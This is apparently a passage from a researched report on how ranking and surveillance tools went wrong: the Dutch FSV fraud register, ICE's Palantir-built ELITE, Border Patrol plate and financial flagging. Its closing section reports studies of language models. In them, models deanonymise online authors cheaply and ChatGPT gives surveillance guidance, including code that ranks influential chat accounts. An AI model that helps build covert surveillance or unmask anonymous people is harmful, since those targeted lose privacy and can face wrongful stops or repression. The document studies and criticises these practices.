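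Deputies used Pasco's list for home visits, as the office intended, and the list did not pass from one department to another as Chicago's did. Whether the visits went beyond the list's stated purpose depends on whether one accepts the spokeswoman's statement of that purpose or the deputy's.

### The Dutch tax office's fraud register

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax office used a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), roughly "fraud signalling facility", which had no ranking of its own. The fullest account is *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation report by the Dutch data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

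Staff filled the register, FSV, with "signals", which included tips from neighbours, police reports, other agencies' requests for information, and tax returns that selection software had flagged. When an employee entered a new signal, the program showed how many times the person already appeared. An internal assessment explained that one tip counted for nothing, but two might justify an investigation. Three other models, which looked for risky VAT returns, treated an entry in FSV as a warning sign, so a flag from one tool could help to raise a flag in another.

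By the end, FSV held 542,284 signals about at least 244,273 people, plus some 30,000 entrepreneurs. At least 1,782 of the people were minors when staff added them.

The manual gave several purposes, such as recording signs of fraud, spotting trends and collecting "other relevant information". The regulator found this too vague, and one large group of entries seems to have had no purpose left. Until early 2018 the department for private taxpayers uploaded flagged returns in bulk, although it no longer used FSV to fight fraud. The upload ticked the box marked "fraud" by default. An employee told the regulator that about 80% of these returns had needed a correction, and that staff had assumed nothing would happen with the entries. A return can need correcting without being fraudulent, for example because someone forgot a receipt or misread the rules on deductions.

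Other entries were wrong because nobody updated them. An employee in the small-business department said that when someone wrote in about a neighbour's big car, staff thought nine times out of ten that the tip was unfounded. They registered it anyway. If an investigation then cleared the neighbour, the department did not normally record that in FSV, so the suspicion stayed there.

The tax office scrutinised some people's returns and claims more closely because they were in the FSV register. For the same reason, it automatically refused some people in debt a payment plan or a debt settlement. Most of them did not know the register existed, and letters asking them for more information did not mention it. Some counter staff could see that a person was in the register but not why, so they could not tell a proven fraudster from someone reported by a jealous neighbour.

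About 560 employees had access to FSV at the end of 2013 and more than 5,000 in May 2019, because managers had included it in the standard set of programs for many jobs. About 3,700 of them did not need it. As an emergency measure, the office changed the register's internal web address and sent the new one to about 1,300 people. It never withdrew the other employees' permissions, so any of them who guessed or heard the new address could still get in. The logs recorded which screen an employee had opened, but not whose record.

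Tax office staff could also export entries from the FSV register to spreadsheets. PwC's *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022) examined about 300,000 e-mails from 18 shared mailboxes and found 536 cases in which the office had passed FSV information to outsiders. These cases involved more than 12,000 people. Around 90% of the disclosures went to public bodies such as municipalities and benefit agencies, but most of the people appeared in four e-mails with exported lists. Three of these e-mails went to consultancies that were probably working for the tax office at the time, and one went to an employee's private account. PwC identified about 125 more mailboxes that looked relevant and concluded that the true extent of the sharing was much larger. Copies remained after the office switched FSV off. In a letter published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2023), the government reported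 finding 47 internal e-mails with lists of people in the register.

The tax office knew about many of these problems early. According to a minister's later letter to the Tweede Kamer, a draft impact assessment from January 2019 had already noted that too many employees had access to the register, there was little logging and nobody deleted old data. The register ran for another 13 months. Journalists asked about it on 10 February 2020. The two responsible ministers, Vijlbrief and Van Huffelen (2020), said they first heard of it eight days later, and the office turned it off on 27 February.

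In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax office €3.7 million, or less than €14 for each person in the register. The office did not appeal, according to Privacy-Web's *Belastingdienst deelde honderden keren FSV-informatie met derden*.

### What defenders of ranking can point to

None of this proves that the police or the tax office would have chosen people more fairly without software. The best evidence in favour of such software comes from the Philadelphia study mentioned earlier, in which an algorithm outperformed officers and analysts. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi (2019), in *Harm-focused offender triage and prioritization*, scored offenders by the harm of their past crimes, so that a shooting counted for much more than a theft. The list was bound to do well when judged by past harm, since that is how it was built, but it is more telling that the people it picked were also involved in gun crime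 more often than those the professionals named. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi suggest, as a compromise, that police start with the score and then add what they know from intelligence and investigations.

The comparison does not tell us whether the people on the list, or their neighbours, were any safer afterwards.

Defenders of such lists can point to focused deterrence, in which police, social services and local residents work together to identify the people and groups most at risk of violence. They tell these people directly that the violence has to stop and offer them help. Police act against those who carry on only as a last resort. Thomas Abt told the National Academies workshop that a review of 24 tests had found noteworthy reductions in crime in 19 of them. None of the tests assigned places or people at random, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, but 19 out of 24 is a strong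 record for crime prevention.

Focused deterrence also selects people, but according to Abt it uses simple methods and limited data on actual criminal conduct, and most of the work comes after the selection. Chicago's Custom Notification visits shared some of its features, including the offer of help and the threat of harsher treatment, but the early list came with no clear plan for the people on it. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, who study the prediction of gun violence, calculate that it could be worth spending up to $190,900 per person on a programme that halved someone's chance of being shot, but such a programme is hard to find.

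### Would better accuracy have helped?

In all three cases, staff could easily find out that a person was on the list, and either had no firm rules about what to do next or had rules that encouraged harassment. Officers in Los Angeles had the same wide discretion under LASER. In two of the cases, the meaning of an entry also changed as it passed from one person to another. In Chicago, a risk of being shot came to be read as gang membership, and in the Netherlands, a mistake on a tax return came to be read as fraud.

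None of the three offices stopped purely of its own accord. Chicago's programme ended as its grant ran out, after a campaign by local residents that Ferguson gives much of the credit. The Pasco sheriff was facing a trial, and the Dutch tax office was under scrutiny from journalists. This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public, since a list that an office quietly corrects or drops will seldom reach a court or a newspaper. For the same reason, the three cases cannot show how often lists go wrong.

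The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) records that the Dutch regulator set a separate fine for each violation. We can use these amounts as a rough test of whether the problem was simply that the software was not good enough.

| Violation | Fine | Would accurate records have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis for the register | €1,000,000 | No |
| Purpose not specified in advance | €750,000 | No |
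| Incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 | Yes |
| Inadequate security | €500,000 | No |
| Privacy officer consulted too late | €450,000 | No |
| Data kept too long | €250,000 | No |

Only about a fifth of the total was for inaccuracy. However, the amounts reflect how the regulator viewed each breach of the law, not how much harm it caused. For a family that could not get a payment plan because of a box ticked by default, the false entry probably mattered most. Better accuracy would have improved FSV more than the other two lists, and much of the remedy was clerical. Staff needed to leave the box empty until someone had established fraud, and to record when an investigation cleared a person.

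In Pasco County, accuracy would have made less difference. A more accurate score might have shortened the list and spared some families. But even if everyone on the list would have committed another burglary, deputies would still have had no right to go behind a house late at night and knock on the window, as body-camera footage shows them doing, and parents would still have received citations for their grass because of something their son might do. The sheriff's three admissions were about how deputies behaved at people's homes, and they would apply equally to a list with no mistakes.

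Chicago is the strongest case against relying on a better model to solve the problem. Fresher data would certainly have helped, because a score from August 2016 is a poor guide to who is in danger in December 2018. But even in the successor model's highest tier, people had only an estimated 27–35% chance of shooting someone or being shot within 18 months, so an officer who expected violence from any one of them would usually have been wrong. Better predictions would have made the home visits more useful if the visitors had something to offer. They could also have made the link with enhanced prosecution more unjust, because the model mainly predicted who would be shot. As it improved, commanders who relied on the score would more often have chosen future victims for longer prison sentences.

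## How have ranking tools been used for mass surveillance, repression and military targeting?

The police in Chicago and Pasco County ranked people they had already arrested or suspected of a crime. Other tools start with a much larger population, such as everyone who has dealt with an immigration office or driven past a roadside camera. Two agencies in the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) search this way. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has a tool called ELITE that maps possible targets. The Border Patrol looks for suspicious patterns in drivers' journeys and finances, then asks local police to stop the drivers it suspects.

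Neither agency has fully explained its methods. Most of what outsiders know comes from a leaked manual, court testimony, former officials and a few official records, so some claims are much better supported than others.

### ELITE's map of possible targets

ELITE stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. The data-analysis company Palantir supplies it, and ICE put it into operation in June 2025, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's inventory of AI systems.

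404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a January 2026 report drawing on a leaked user guide, gives the fullest description. Officers filter people on a map by criteria such as location or criminality. They can pick people one at a time or draw a shape around an area to see everyone inside it. Each person has a file with a name, photograph, date of birth, address and the number the government gives each immigrant. Officers can also look up to 50 people up at once. Supervisors approve the selections before anyone goes out to make arrests.

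Each address has a confidence score out of 100. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25. The score depends on the address's source and how recent the information is. The sources include the Department of Health and Human Services, the citizenship agency and "CLEAR", which is probably a database that Thomson Reuters sells.

The score therefore measures how likely ICE is to find someone, not how dangerous the person is. A harmless person who renewed their health insurance last week could score higher than a gang leader who moves every month. The two decimal places also suggest more precision than anyone has demonstrated, since 404 Media's account contains no figure for how often people live at an address that scores 77.25.

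The guide was leaked, but other evidence supports it. The tool's long, unusual name also appears in an addendum to a $29.9 million Palantir contract, and an ICE officer has described the map under oath.

### The raid in Woodburn

On 30 October 2025, ICE officers waited in three unmarked vehicles outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon. They then broke the window of a van and pulled out a 45-year-old woman. Her lawyers say officers arrested her and more than 30 other people in a "dragnet". She sued under the initials M-J-M-A-, and the case produced most of the public evidence about how ICE uses ELITE.

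A deportation officer identified in court records as JB testified that the app was "kind of like Google Maps". It shows how many people live in an area and how likely they are to be there. JB said officers would choose a place with many people over a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there. Another agent testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

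In an invented example of how that order affects the ranking, a team can visit either a house or an apartment complex and treats each score as a percentage chance.

| | House | Apartment complex |
|---|---|---|
| People on the map | 1 | 40 |
| Confidence score for each | 95 | 40 |
| People on the map whom officers can expect to live there | 0.95 | 16 |
| All residents | 4 | 300 |

The house address is far more reliable, and the man there may have a conviction for a violent crime. But a team that needs eight arrests will go to the complex, even if nobody there has a criminal record. This turns a list of people into a ranking of places, with the most serious case at the bottom.

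The officers outside the complex also do not know which of the 300 residents are the 16 on the map. If they questioned people in the order they came out, they would have to question about half the residents to find eight of the 16. In practice, officers narrow the search by checking licence plates and faces, and in Woodburn both checks went badly.

Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts the events using Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's opinion of 27 February 2026. The officers saw a man get into a white van, ran the plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. One officer later photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app. The app returned a possible match, but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second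 search returned someone else.

The opinion also records officers' testimony that ELITE mapped people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities. It could include people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens. According to the testimony, ELITE's leads were "generally speaking" "not accurate". In the invented complex, some of the 16 might therefore be Americans, and the team would have to question even more people to make its eight arrests.

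Judge Kasubhai wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. He issued a preliminary injunction, a provisional order, because the plaintiffs were likely to prove that ICE had made unlawful arrests. Before arresting someone without a warrant, an officer must assess whether the person would probably escape before one could be obtained, and the judge found that ICE had probably not done this properly. The government argued that ICE's acting director had solved the problem in a January memo by telling agents to make and record this assessment every time. The judge doubted that agents' conduct on the street matched the memo. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* lists the case as ongoing.

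The order concerns the arrests and does not bar ICE from using ELITE, so officers could comply with it and still choose where to go by counting pins.

When officers choose crowded places for operations, bystanders are predictably affected. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* quotes Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, defending officers in Minneapolis who had told people to prove that they were citizens. Noem called this "targeted enforcement" and argued that officers on an operation may ask the people around a target who they are and why they are there. Such questioning affects hardly anyone if the target lives alone in a farmhouse, but it could affect hundreds of people in an apartment complex.

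### What Palantir and the government reply

Neither Palantir nor DHS answered 404 Media's questions in January. In a March reply to a letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific individuals, such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. It denied that the tool was for "mass prioritization" of places where many such people might live, and denied building a master database that would combine different departments' records.

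Palantir makes a reasonable case for bringing records together. ELITE's data include whether a court has paused someone's removal and whether the person has a status that rules it out. An officer who sees this can leave the person alone, and an officer with an up-to-date address is less likely to go to the wrong home. Inaccurate leads weaken this argument but don't refute it, because ICE might be using even worse records without the tool.

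EFF answered that the company's description conflicts with the evidence, citing JB's testimony and a user guide instruction on how to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". The instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the guide defines Special Operations as groups of "pre-defined aliens" chosen by ICE's leaders. An officer who displays all of them may still be looking at a list of specific individuals. JB's testimony and the feature that lets officers draw a shape on the map are much harder for Palantir to explain. Palantir may have intended ELITE for finding named people, but the tool also lets officers compare neighbourhoods.

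The company stresses that its software keeps a permanent log of everything users do. In Woodburn, such a log might show that an officer had selected an apartment complex, which the officer was allowed to do.

DHS gives an even narrower account of ELITE in its inventory entry, where it says that the tool's language models only extract addresses from documents such as warrants and that officers check the results before they act. Feng and Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, argue that the entry seriously understates what the tool does. The entry may be accurate but incomplete, if DHS counted only the language models as AI and left out the map.

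404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that the advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued ICE and DHS under freedom-of-information law for their unredacted correspondence with Palantir, the contracts and the training material. These documents may settle some of the open questions about ELITE. The lawsuit does not ask the court to stop ICE from using the tool.

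### Addresses from health insurance

The most contentious of ELITE's sources is the health department, which runs Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2025 ICE signed an agreement that would give it the personal data of nearly 80 million Medicaid patients (Bove, 2026, *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data*). Patients supplied their addresses to get medical care, so using them for immigration enforcement is repurposing.

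More than 20 Democratic attorneys general sued. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the health department to share certain details, such as home addresses and dates of birth, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. On 7 January 2026 officials sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another dataset, of refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

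Chhabria warned the government in April that it could not use the data unless it was careful enough with them. In late May he temporarily stopped the sharing. ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received.

In July the government admitted that health officials had accidentally sent ICE the same file again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy. A day later it searched more broadly and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE section chief told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every version.

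Court filings then showed that ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir. The plaintiffs asked how the government knew that its contractors had deleted the file. Officials replied that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. This is poor evidence of deletion, because someone could have downloaded the file before it disappeared. Palantir says it deleted the dataset on the government's instructions.

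None of the filings that NHPR describes shows that the January file entered ELITE. The file cannot have contributed to the Woodburn raid, which took place more than two months earlier. The user guide confirms that ELITE receives addresses from the health department, but it doesn't specify which patients' addresses or what limits apply.

The episode resembles the Dutch tax office's trouble with exported spreadsheets. In this case, though, the US government lost track of copies while a federal judge was supervising the data and more than 20 states were watching. This is the best-documented failure involving ELITE, because the government's accounts come from sworn declarations and court filings, but it concerns the data and not the ranking.

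The patients the order covers may also be impossible to separate cleanly from everyone else. Bove quotes KFF, a health-policy research organisation, which could not isolate immigrants without lawful status in the Medicaid data given to researchers. If the government's data are similar, any attempt to send only the permitted records would require guesswork or other databases.

### ImmigrationOS

Palantir is also building a larger system called ImmigrationOS, which extends a case-management platform the company has run for ICE since 2014. That platform draws on records from the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the database of foreign students. Agents can use it to look up someone's relatives, employer, schooling and phone records.

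ICE agreed to pay about $30 million for the extension in April 2025. According to the contract documents that Feng and Stanley describe, ImmigrationOS is supposed to help ICE select and arrest people for deportation, track those who leave by themselves or overstay a visa, and manage the logistics of removal. Selection could draw on immigration records, criminal histories and earlier affiliations.

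According to 404 Media, Palantir's work for ICE focused on criminal investigations until President Trump's second term, when it moved into deportation. A platform for building cases against smugglers thus became the basis for choosing whom to deport. ICE wrote the new purpose into a contract and paid for it, so this is better described as repurposing than as function creep.

The evidence about ImmigrationOS is official but limited, because it comes from contracts, which describe what ICE hopes to buy. They do not show whether the system works, how it weighs an "affiliation" against a conviction, or how many people ICE has arrested because of it. A prototype was due in September 2025.

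### Drivers with unusual journeys

The Border Patrol's programme monitors anyone who drives past its cameras, whereas ELITE starts with people who have had some contact with the immigration system. Tau and Burke (2025) describe the programme in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation. They spoke to eight anonymous former officials with direct knowledge of the programme and read thousands of pages of court records, permits, police reports and other documents.

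Cameras photograph licence plates, and software reads each plate number and records it with the place and time. Over months this produces a record of a vehicle's usual movements, which the agency calls "patterns of life". An anomaly-detection algorithm then flags vehicles whose routes look abnormal, and analysts inspect the results. Tau and Burke could not determine how the software defines an odd route or a suspiciously quick return, but they found that agents treated driving on back roads, renting a car and making short trips to the border region as grounds for suspicion.

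An agent who thinks a flagged car is worth investigating can ask local police to stop it. The police find a traffic offence, such as a dangling air freshener or a failure to signal, and do not mention the tip. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops.

In 2022 sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man, at the Border Patrol's request. Federal agents knew that he had driven to a Texas town, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and met a female colleague there in the morning. The two had then gone to a business meeting. The deputies held Schott at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

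A stop can also be expensive. In February 2025 police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He was carrying parcels from immigrant families in South Carolina. The police found no contraband, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to keep the cash and the truck. The employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

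Nobody outside the agency knows how often the stops succeed. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure that started from plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

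These statements might all be honest, because the three men worked in different places and may have been counting different things. The 85% figure is still hard to believe as an average for the whole programme, given the base-rate problem. If one driver in 10,000 carries contraband, flagged drivers would have to be 8,500 times as likely as the average driver to carry it. A patient agent who picks a few promising cases from many flags might reach 85%, but an algorithm that reacts to short trips and rental cars almost certainly would not.

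Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, could resolve this by publishing the number of stops and how many of them found something. Instead, it has tried to keep the programme hidden. Former officials say the agency would propose dropping charges rather than reveal details of its cameras in court. CBP's lawyers and staff told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records from the Associated Press. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which hid where the tip had come from.

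This secrecy also harms the agency's own work. A driver who does not know about the flag cannot explain that the trip was for a business meeting. If the report records only a traffic stop, an analyst may never learn that the prediction was wrong.

CBP replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework". It declined to give operational details, citing national security. In a 2017 policy, the agency wrote that it might hide cameras for a set period during an investigation and would remove them afterwards. But in October 2025 an Associated Press photographer visited more than two dozen Arizona sites named in permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still in place.

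The programme began about a decade ago as a way to catch smugglers near the border. By 2025 it had cameras around Phoenix and Detroit, and the Border Patrol could draw on licence-plate readers run by the DEA, private companies and local police. For a time, the company Flock Safety gave the agency access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states. Through this function creep, an agency responsible for the border can now follow ordinary journeys across much of the country.

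The main claims do not depend on the anonymous interviews, which would be weak evidence by themselves. Court testimony describes the Schott stop, police and court records describe the one in Kingsville, and the Associated Press obtained more than 70 pages of group chats in which federal agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips about drivers. CBP told Congress in a budget request that its system helps identify "travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". The claims about the algorithm are the least certain, because they come mainly from former officials.

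### Drivers with unusual finances

The Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' finances are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. 404 Media revealed them in September 2026 in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, which identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, Spokane on the Canadian border and Laredo on the Mexican border. CBP would not say whether other sectors had teams.

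The evidence comes from one traffic stop in May 2026, when Kyle Olson was driving across Montana from a job at a licensed cannabis farm in California to his home in Wisconsin. Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol analyst, had searched law-enforcement databases and found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, Phelps also reviewed Olson's criminal history and sent the information to a sergeant in the Montana Highway Patrol. The sergeant stopped Olson, officially for an obstructed licence plate.

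According to the sergeant's record of the tip, quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, Phelps had identified a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking". A pattern in someone's finances was thus presented as a fact about a vehicle, much as a risk of being shot had been treated as gang membership in Chicago.

Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. He had cannabis products in the car, and the authorities later charged him with possession with intent to distribute. The prediction was right in the narrow sense that police found the drugs they were looking for.

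This one stop does not show how often such flags are right, or even that the financial analysis helped. Phelps had also seen Olson's earlier arrests, which might have been enough to attract attention. CBP declined to say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software or the analyst flagged wages from a cannabis farm, large cash withdrawals or something else. It is also unclear whether the team ranks people by score.

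This is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview because Phelps wrote and signed an official explanation, and Olson received a copy. But it covers only one driver. In a general reply, CBP said it uses "intelligence-informed analysis and planning" in line with the law and its privacy rules.

Parallel construction is the practice of building a separate, ordinary-looking explanation for a case that began with a secret tip. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, argues that software is starting to supply the suspicion that police used to need evidence for. He links the plate flags, the financial flags and ELITE, and notes that JB did not know what data ELITE's recommendations were based on.

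A former Border Patrol official who spoke to Tau and Burke was less concerned. Agents had always developed hunches about which vehicles smugglers might use and then looked for a legal reason to stop them, the official said, and the software was a more sophisticated version of the same practice. This is a fair description of the older practice, and courts dealt with pretexts for stops long before agents used algorithms. But the cameras cover millions of drivers, far more than agents could see or hear about themselves. Defenders of ranking also argue that a formula can be examined in a way that a hunch cannot, but the Border Patrol keeps its formula secret.

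### A method from the Iraq war

The phrase "patterns of life" was in use long before the Border Patrol adopted it. The ACLU of Maine traces the practice to mass aerial surveillance during the Iraq war, which aimed to find fighters planting roadside bombs. The organisation says it is unclear how effective the practice is, and that doing it on a large scale requires watching everyone all the time.

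The military and police versions both record the movements of a whole population, work out what is normal and look for exceptions. Both also have a base-rate problem. They differ mostly in the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken police stop may delay a driver for an hour or lead to a loss of money, such as the $20,000 that Gutierrez Lugo's employer lost. When an army chooses whom to attack, a mistake can kill someone before they can explain an unusual journey.

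Police in American cities have also used forms of this method. Baltimore police tried aerial surveillance similar to that used in Iraq, and the courts struck it down in 2021. Search logs from Flock's network of license-plate readers show that police across the country have regularly entered "pattern of life" as their reason for a search, which describes a technique rather than what the driver is suspected of doing.

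Suppliers also work for both kinds of customer. In its letter to EFF, Palantir says it has been building principles of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war, into its defence platform. It says it began this several years ago without a legal requirement or a government request. This would be a valuable safeguard if it works, but the letter gives no example of a military decision that it changed.

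### Critics and protesters

None of the above is political repression in the usual sense of a government targeting its critics, for which the evidence is weaker. EFF's letter to Palantir cited an incident in which an officer scanned the faces of protesters and observers and threatened to put them in a "nice little database". Palantir answered that it was not involved in any database of protesters and did not know of one.

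EFF called this denial a red herring because its concern was what ICE could do with the tools, not whether a single database existed. EFF is right that officers do not need a special database if they can search several ordinary ones from one screen. But an officer's threat on the street is poor evidence that such a database exists, and it does not show that anyone has ranked protesters.

According to Gizmodo, 404 Media found that Flock had used a webinar to show police how to monitor a "No Kings" protest with its system. The demonstration combined plate readers with live video, traffic data and other police databases. Police have ordinary reasons to watch a large crowd, such as keeping traffic moving, but the same system would give them the plate number of every car parked near the protest. Those numbers would be a convenient seed set for a network search of the kind described earlier. Nothing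 in Gizmodo's account suggests that police have run such a search, though they could do so without buying or building anything new.

### Where misuse depends on the policy

ICE bought ELITE to find people for deportation and uses it for that, so most of what happened in Woodburn may not count as misuse in the narrow sense of departing from a tool's stated purpose. Better software would not settle the disagreement over this use. People who want the government to deport as many people as possible will see a map of crowded addresses as an efficient use of officers' time, while those who think deportation should be for serious criminals will see it as a way of avoiding the harder work of finding those criminals.

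Palantir describes ELITE as a tool for "prioritized enforcement" against people such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. If that is its purpose, officers depart from it whenever they pick a building for the number of pins. Anyone who accepts Palantir's account should regard JB's testimony as evidence of misuse, whatever they think about deportation.

A person could support strict border control and still object to three other practices, as many people who want burglars in prison would object to how Pasco's deputies treated families. The government repeatedly broke the limits a judge had set on the Medicaid data. ICE probably made arrests in Oregon without an assessment that federal law requires. The Border Patrol's partners wrote reports that hid the reason for a stop from drivers and courts.

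The suppliers' responsibility is harder to judge. Feng and Stanley suggest asking whether a company built something specially for an abusive policy or sold a general product. They write that nobody would blame Microsoft if border agents kept their lists in an Excel spreadsheet. ELITE is much closer to a custom-built tool, since Palantir has a contract to keep configuring it for ICE. The test works less well for plate readers, because the company sells every town the same product and a town may buy it to find stolen cars. The Border Patrol became able to monitor so many American roads largely by connecting to cameras that others had already bought.

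## What do general-purpose language models change?

ICE has paid Palantir tens of millions of dollars for software that gathers records about people and helps officers choose among them. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work for anyone with an account. They can read a person's posts, link accounts that belong to the same author, write up what they find and sort the results by any criterion the user describes. Each of these tasks used to require a trained analyst or a specialised product.

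General-purpose language models have made it easier to read large amounts of text, and many people have written enough in public to reveal more about themselves than they intended. Nobody can get Medicaid addresses or a month of licence-plate records by asking ChatGPT, so agencies with large databases still have an advantage in access to such records.

### Naming anonymous authors

The best measurements of the effort involved come from experiments on identifying people who write online under invented names. Researchers have long been able to identify people in structured data, for example by matching anonymous film ratings on Netflix with public ones on IMDb. Identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator hours, so investigators did it only for important targets. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave this task to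 a language model that could search the web.

The experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each person had written and removed names, links and usernames. The searching model then tried to identify each author. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, and almost always gave no name in the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

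At that price, trying to identify the people behind 10,000 anonymous accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000. An investigator who needed three hours for each account would take about 17 years of full-time work. Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, so the main change is in cost, not ability. Cost matters because a shortage of staff has always limited surveillance. The Metropolitan Police score tens of thousands of suspects for the V100 list, but local teams write profiles of only the top 100. An office that can buy a profile for a few dollars has less reason to stop at 100.

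The 67% is probably too high for people who try hard to stay anonymous, since everyone in the test had once published the link to their real name. A smaller test used people who were anonymous. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had released interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues used a model to try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It produced names for 11, and 9 of the names appeared to be right, though there were no confirmed identities to check them against.

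For larger searches, the researchers built a four-step method. A model extracts clues from each account, a similarity search finds the closest profiles in a database, a model compares the best candidates, and the method names a match only if its confidence score is high enough. With the threshold set for 99% precision, this method matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. At the same precision, it found only 2.8% of matches when linking the accounts of people who discussed films on Reddit, probably because people reveal less about themselves when they talk about films than when they talk about work.

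In most of these tests, every account had a match somewhere in the database. A real search would include many people who are not in it, so the base-rate problem would apply again. At 99% precision, the method gave a wrong name for about 0.5% of the Hacker News accounts. Suppose a police force runs it on 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people in its database, and the rate of wrong names stays the same. The force would get about 45 right names and 46 wrong ones, so an officer who relied on the 99% figure would be wrong about roughly half the people named.

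### Help with building the tools

Language models can also help someone build a surveillance system. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), Hussain and Nicholas Vincent put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT through its public website, without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in 33 cases (60%). In response to one request, it wrote a program that silently logs a group chat, maps the connections between people and ranks the ten most influential accounts. The program is a small candidate-prioritisation tool, and its ranking method is closely related to PageRank.

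The 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance and stresses that such a rate describes only the prompts tested. Each request ran once, a single person judged the answers, and the website did not show which version of the model was answering. Some of the requests could also have come from an honest customer, such as an airport that wants a design for a face-recognition system with 500 cameras.

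ChatGPT answered six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as cameras and sensors, but only two of the seven about automated systems that watch people with little human review. It seems to have treated the infrastructure requests as ordinary engineering, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

Hussain accepts that much of this guidance is probably available already, scattered across manuals and forums. A chatbot can put it together, adapt it to the user's situation and answer follow-up questions. This may matter little to a skilled surveillance engineer but a great deal to a police force without one. The study did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so it does not show how large the advantage is.

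### What the providers have caught

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users were working on tools to monitor social media. They used ChatGPT to analyse documents, write sales pitches and correct code. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Accounts Misusing ChatGPT for Surveillance and Influence Campaigns* (2025), the monitoring system was meant to collect real-time data about anti-China protests. Hussain adds that its promotional material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad.

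A year later, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against opponents in China and abroad. These routine editing requests gave OpenAI a view of the wider effort, and it concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a large and sustained campaign to suppress dissent.

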